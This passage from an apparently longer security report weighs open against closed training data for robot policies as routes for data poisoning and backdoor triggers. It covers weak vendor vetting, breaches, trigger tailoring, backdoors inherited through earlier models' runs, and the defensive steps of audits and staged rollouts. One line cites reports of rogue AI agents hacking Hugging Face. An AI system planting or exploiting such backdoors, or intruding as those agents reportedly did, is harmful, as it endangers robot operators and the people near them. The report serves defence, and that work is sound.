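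| Who is accountable? | Often an uploader with no contract and no known name | The vendor, as far as its contract goes |
| How fast can someone find and withdraw a fault? | Anyone can report it, but nobody can recall the copies | The vendor has to notice it, but can then update its robots |

The main argument for openness is that outsiders can find problems and repeat the work. They do find ordinary faults in robot data, such as wrong frame counts and ambiguous labels, but nobody has shown that public inspection catches deliberate poisoning.

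Public data may also receive little scrutiny. Hugging Face found that about half the models on the Hub had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. If dataset downloads are similarly uneven, the person about to train on a rarely downloaded dataset may be the first to examine it closely.

The main argument for closed data is that a company can choose its contributors. This is an advantage when a dozen employees record everything in one building, because an outsider can't simply upload an episode. The advantage is much smaller when the data comes from an app with 44,000 weekly users in more than 100 countries.

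Figure can inspect its videos, but it receives too much footage for people to watch all of it. The app receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, which would take 5,400 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. About every eight minutes, it receives as many hours as community version 3 contains.

Figure therefore depends on software to screen the videos. The Rundown AI describes filtering, fraud review and duplicate removal. These checks should catch people who upload the same video twice to get paid twice, but an attacker could send original videos that follow all the rules. It is unclear whether videos of people could plant a backdoor in a robot, since the attacks in this report used robot recordings or changed the model directly.

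### How outsiders have got into closed pipelines

The best-documented failures at data vendors involve text models. They show weaknesses that a poisoner could use, though not that anyone has poisoned private robot data.

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc magazine investigation into weak vetting in a Scale AI programme for Google. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, wrong information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager said there were no background checks. Scale disputed the story and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. These contributors wanted easy money, but a poisoner could have joined the same way.

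Checking identity documents doesn't help much if the verified person lets someone else do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people trading accounts for Scale's Outlier platform and similar sites. One trader claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. Another took $100 from a reporter and never delivered an account, so some of the offers are scams. But two workers in Kenya showed the reporters images of Canadian and Italian accounts they said they had used. Outlier replied that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

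In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left 85 documents from client projects open to anyone with the link. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the documents included training data and instructions for workers, and outsiders could edit some of the files. Someone who changed the instructions could have made honest workers produce bad data, though the reports don't describe any tampering.

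In March 2026, attackers hid code that stole credentials in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was among thousands of companies affected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A breach notice from Mercor confirms that an intruder downloaded data, and the cybersecurity news site teiss reports that client information was exposed. These reports describe only theft, but an intruder whose stolen credentials allowed changes could also have altered training data.

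Keeping a dataset private doesn't protect it from attacks on the public software around it. Open hosts also lose credentials, as Hugging Face did in a July 2026 intrusion that is now part of a California lawsuit against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Scale's robot laboratory may have much stricter controls than its text platforms. Levin says every piece of data goes through several validation steps, and that Scale fine-tunes models on its labelled data to check that the labels improve performance. Fine-tuning is a good test for careless labels, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

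### What secrecy hides from an attacker

Attackers can study an open base model for as long as they like before choosing a trigger. Tailoring the trigger to the model can make a large difference, as Huang and colleagues found when they redesigned a trigger object. An attacker who couldn't examine the model would have to guess or practise on a similar one.

Secrecy offers less protection against simple attacks. Bühler and Schutera didn't tailor their trigger word to the model's internal workings, but they did copy the victim's own episodes, which an outsider couldn't do with a well-protected private dataset.

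Companies also publish a lot about closed models. Ai and colleagues describe π0.7's cameras, its prompt format and the two outside models it started from. A contractor who records demonstrations can learn even more, including which objects are normally in the room. Secrecy therefore hinders outsiders more than insiders who can already change the data.

### How far a fault spreads and who has to fix it

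Popular open resources can reach many people. NVIDIA says developers have downloaded its open robotics dataset more than 15 million times. That figure may include repeated and automated downloads, so it doesn't show how many robots learned from the data. Users also fine-tune on different tasks and may use different revisions, so a backdoor might work on some of their robots but not others.

A closed fleet is more uniform. One partner of Physical Intelligence runs warehouse robots across the US and is working toward hundreds of deployments. If all of a vendor's robots run the same policy, a trigger that works on one will probably work on the rest. One supplier's mistake can affect a large number of robots. A security flaw at the robot maker Energize Lab, unrelated to training data, left what appeared to be the company's entire fleet of 68,000 robots open to remote takeover, according to TechSpot's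 *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

Central control also makes repair faster, because a vendor can send a clean policy to every connected robot. But the vendor has to discover the problem first, and its customers may not hear about it unless the vendor tells them.

Open-source projects vary in how quickly they fix security problems. Developers removed the malicious LiteLLM code within hours of discovering it, whereas LeRobot's network flaw remained unfixed more than four months after a researcher reported it. No comparable public record exists for faults in closed robot datasets.

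Customers have more power over a vendor than over an anonymous uploader. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, and that a lawsuit accuses Mercor of exposing more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. A robot buyer could also stop paying or sue. But to win damages for a backdoor, the buyer might have to show where it came from, which would be hard without access to the training data.

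### Models that combine open and private sources

Many models are neither fully open nor fully closed.

| Model | Can outsiders run it? | Can outsiders inspect the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Yes | Nearly all the robot data |
| π0 | Yes | The open part only |
| π0.7 | No public weights as of May 2026 | The open part, if the company identifies it |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Only selected testers | No |

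Physical Intelligence (2025) released π0's weights and code, and says it trained the base model on Open X-Embodiment and data from seven of its own robot platforms. Anyone can test π0 for triggers or run a monitor such as TMT on it, but outsiders can't check the company's private data for poisoned episodes. Such monitors can't work with a service that returns only actions, so open weights are still a considerable advantage over one. According to unofficial notes in Chinese, *π₀.₇ (Pi-0.7) 训练范式与数据*, the company had not released π0.7 in the same way.

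Closed models can also inherit problems from open data. π0.7 uses open robot datasets, and *DM0* (2026) describes a VLA trained on its developers' own recordings, Open X-Embodiment and several other public collections. A poisoned public episode could therefore affect a robot whose owner had avoided the Hub.

Adding private data dilutes the poison, but perhaps not by much. If a developer combined 3,800 hours from Open X-Embodiment with 10,000 private hours and sampled every hour equally often, the open data would still supply 28% of the training examples. Developers can choose other proportions, but an attack that depends on the number of poisoned episodes rather than their share of the data might still work after much greater dilution.

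Pre-trained models are another outside source that robot developers build on. Physical Intelligence built its robot policy π0.7 on Gemma3, a model of images and text. It also used BAGEL, an image generator, as the base for the world model that gives π0.7 pictures of its next goal. A backdoor in BAGEL might cause the world model to produce a misleading picture that π0.7 then tries to follow, though nobody appears to have tested this.

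π0.7 also learns from its predecessors' recorded runs. If an earlier model had a backdoor and the trigger appeared in those runs, the new model could learn the same behaviour from them. Deleting the original poisoned episodes would then not be enough. The vendor would also have to find the runs that the earlier model had produced.

### A university laboratory with one arm

A laboratory with one SO-101 arm should usually choose an open base model and record its own fine-tuning data. Its researchers need to explain how they trained a policy, and other laboratories need to be able to repeat the work. If something goes wrong, the direct damage is limited to what one small arm can do, and the laboratory can keep that arm behind a barrier.

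SmolVLA is a good first choice because outsiders can inspect most of its robot data. The laboratory could also use π0, which Physical Intelligence found could be fine-tuned for a variety of tasks with one to 20 hours of data. One hour is 240 episodes of 15 seconds, which a student could record and check in a few days. With π0, however, the laboratory would have to accept pre-training data that nobody outside the company can audit.

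A closed model might perform better. When Google DeepMind tested its On-Device 2 model on the SO-101, the success rate reached 53.3% with the largest amount of training data, compared with 6.7% for the previous version. But a laboratory would have to become a trusted tester to use the model, and other researchers couldn't repeat the laboratory's results without the same access.

If the laboratory uploads its recordings, it also becomes a source for other people. It should publish fixed revisions, protect its Hub account, and remove students' upload rights when they leave. Attackers might want an account that other robot developers trust, even if they have little reason to target one cheap arm.

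### A company with 500 robots

A company with 500 robots has more to lose from a shared backdoor, and more bargaining power with vendors. A closed model makes sense if the vendor gives the company enough information and control to make up for the missing public inspection. The contract should require:

- a list of every open dataset and starting model, with revisions
- the names of data vendors, and a description of how they check their workers
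- access to the training data and weights for an independent auditor
- notice within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, if the vendor finds a breach or poisoned data
- a way to return all 500 robots to an earlier policy

The contract should also cover data from the company's own robots. Stapp (2026) reports in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* that buyers increasingly face contracts that determine whether vendors can train shared models on the buyers' data. Disputes over these terms are normally about trade secrets, but the terms also affect the risk of poisoning. If the vendor trains one model on data from every customer, an intruder who poisons one customer's data could affect the others' robots. The company could ask the vendor for a separate control policy fine-tuned only on the company's own recordings.

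If no vendor accepts these terms, the company can fine-tune an open base model with demonstrations by its own staff. It can run checks that would be too much work for a university laboratory. Checking each episode for two minutes in a pool the size of community version 3 would take about 1,700 hours, which is most of a year's work for one person but only 3.4 hours per robot for this company. The private recordings also need a second reviewer, because the person who records an episode could be the one who poisons it.

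Whichever source it chooses, the company should install a new policy on a few robots first. Five robots that each do 200 runs a day would complete 28,000 runs in four weeks. An object that appears in one run out of 1,000 would turn up about once a day, so the company would have a good chance of noticing if that object triggered a backdoor.

An object that appears once in 100,000 runs would have a 24% chance of turning up during the trial. After the full rollout, it would appear about once a day somewhere in the fleet. The company should save video of failures from all its robots and compare them, because a single failure looks like an accident. If ten failures in two weeks at different warehouses all happened beside a blue mug, that would be a good reason to stop the fleet and test the mug.
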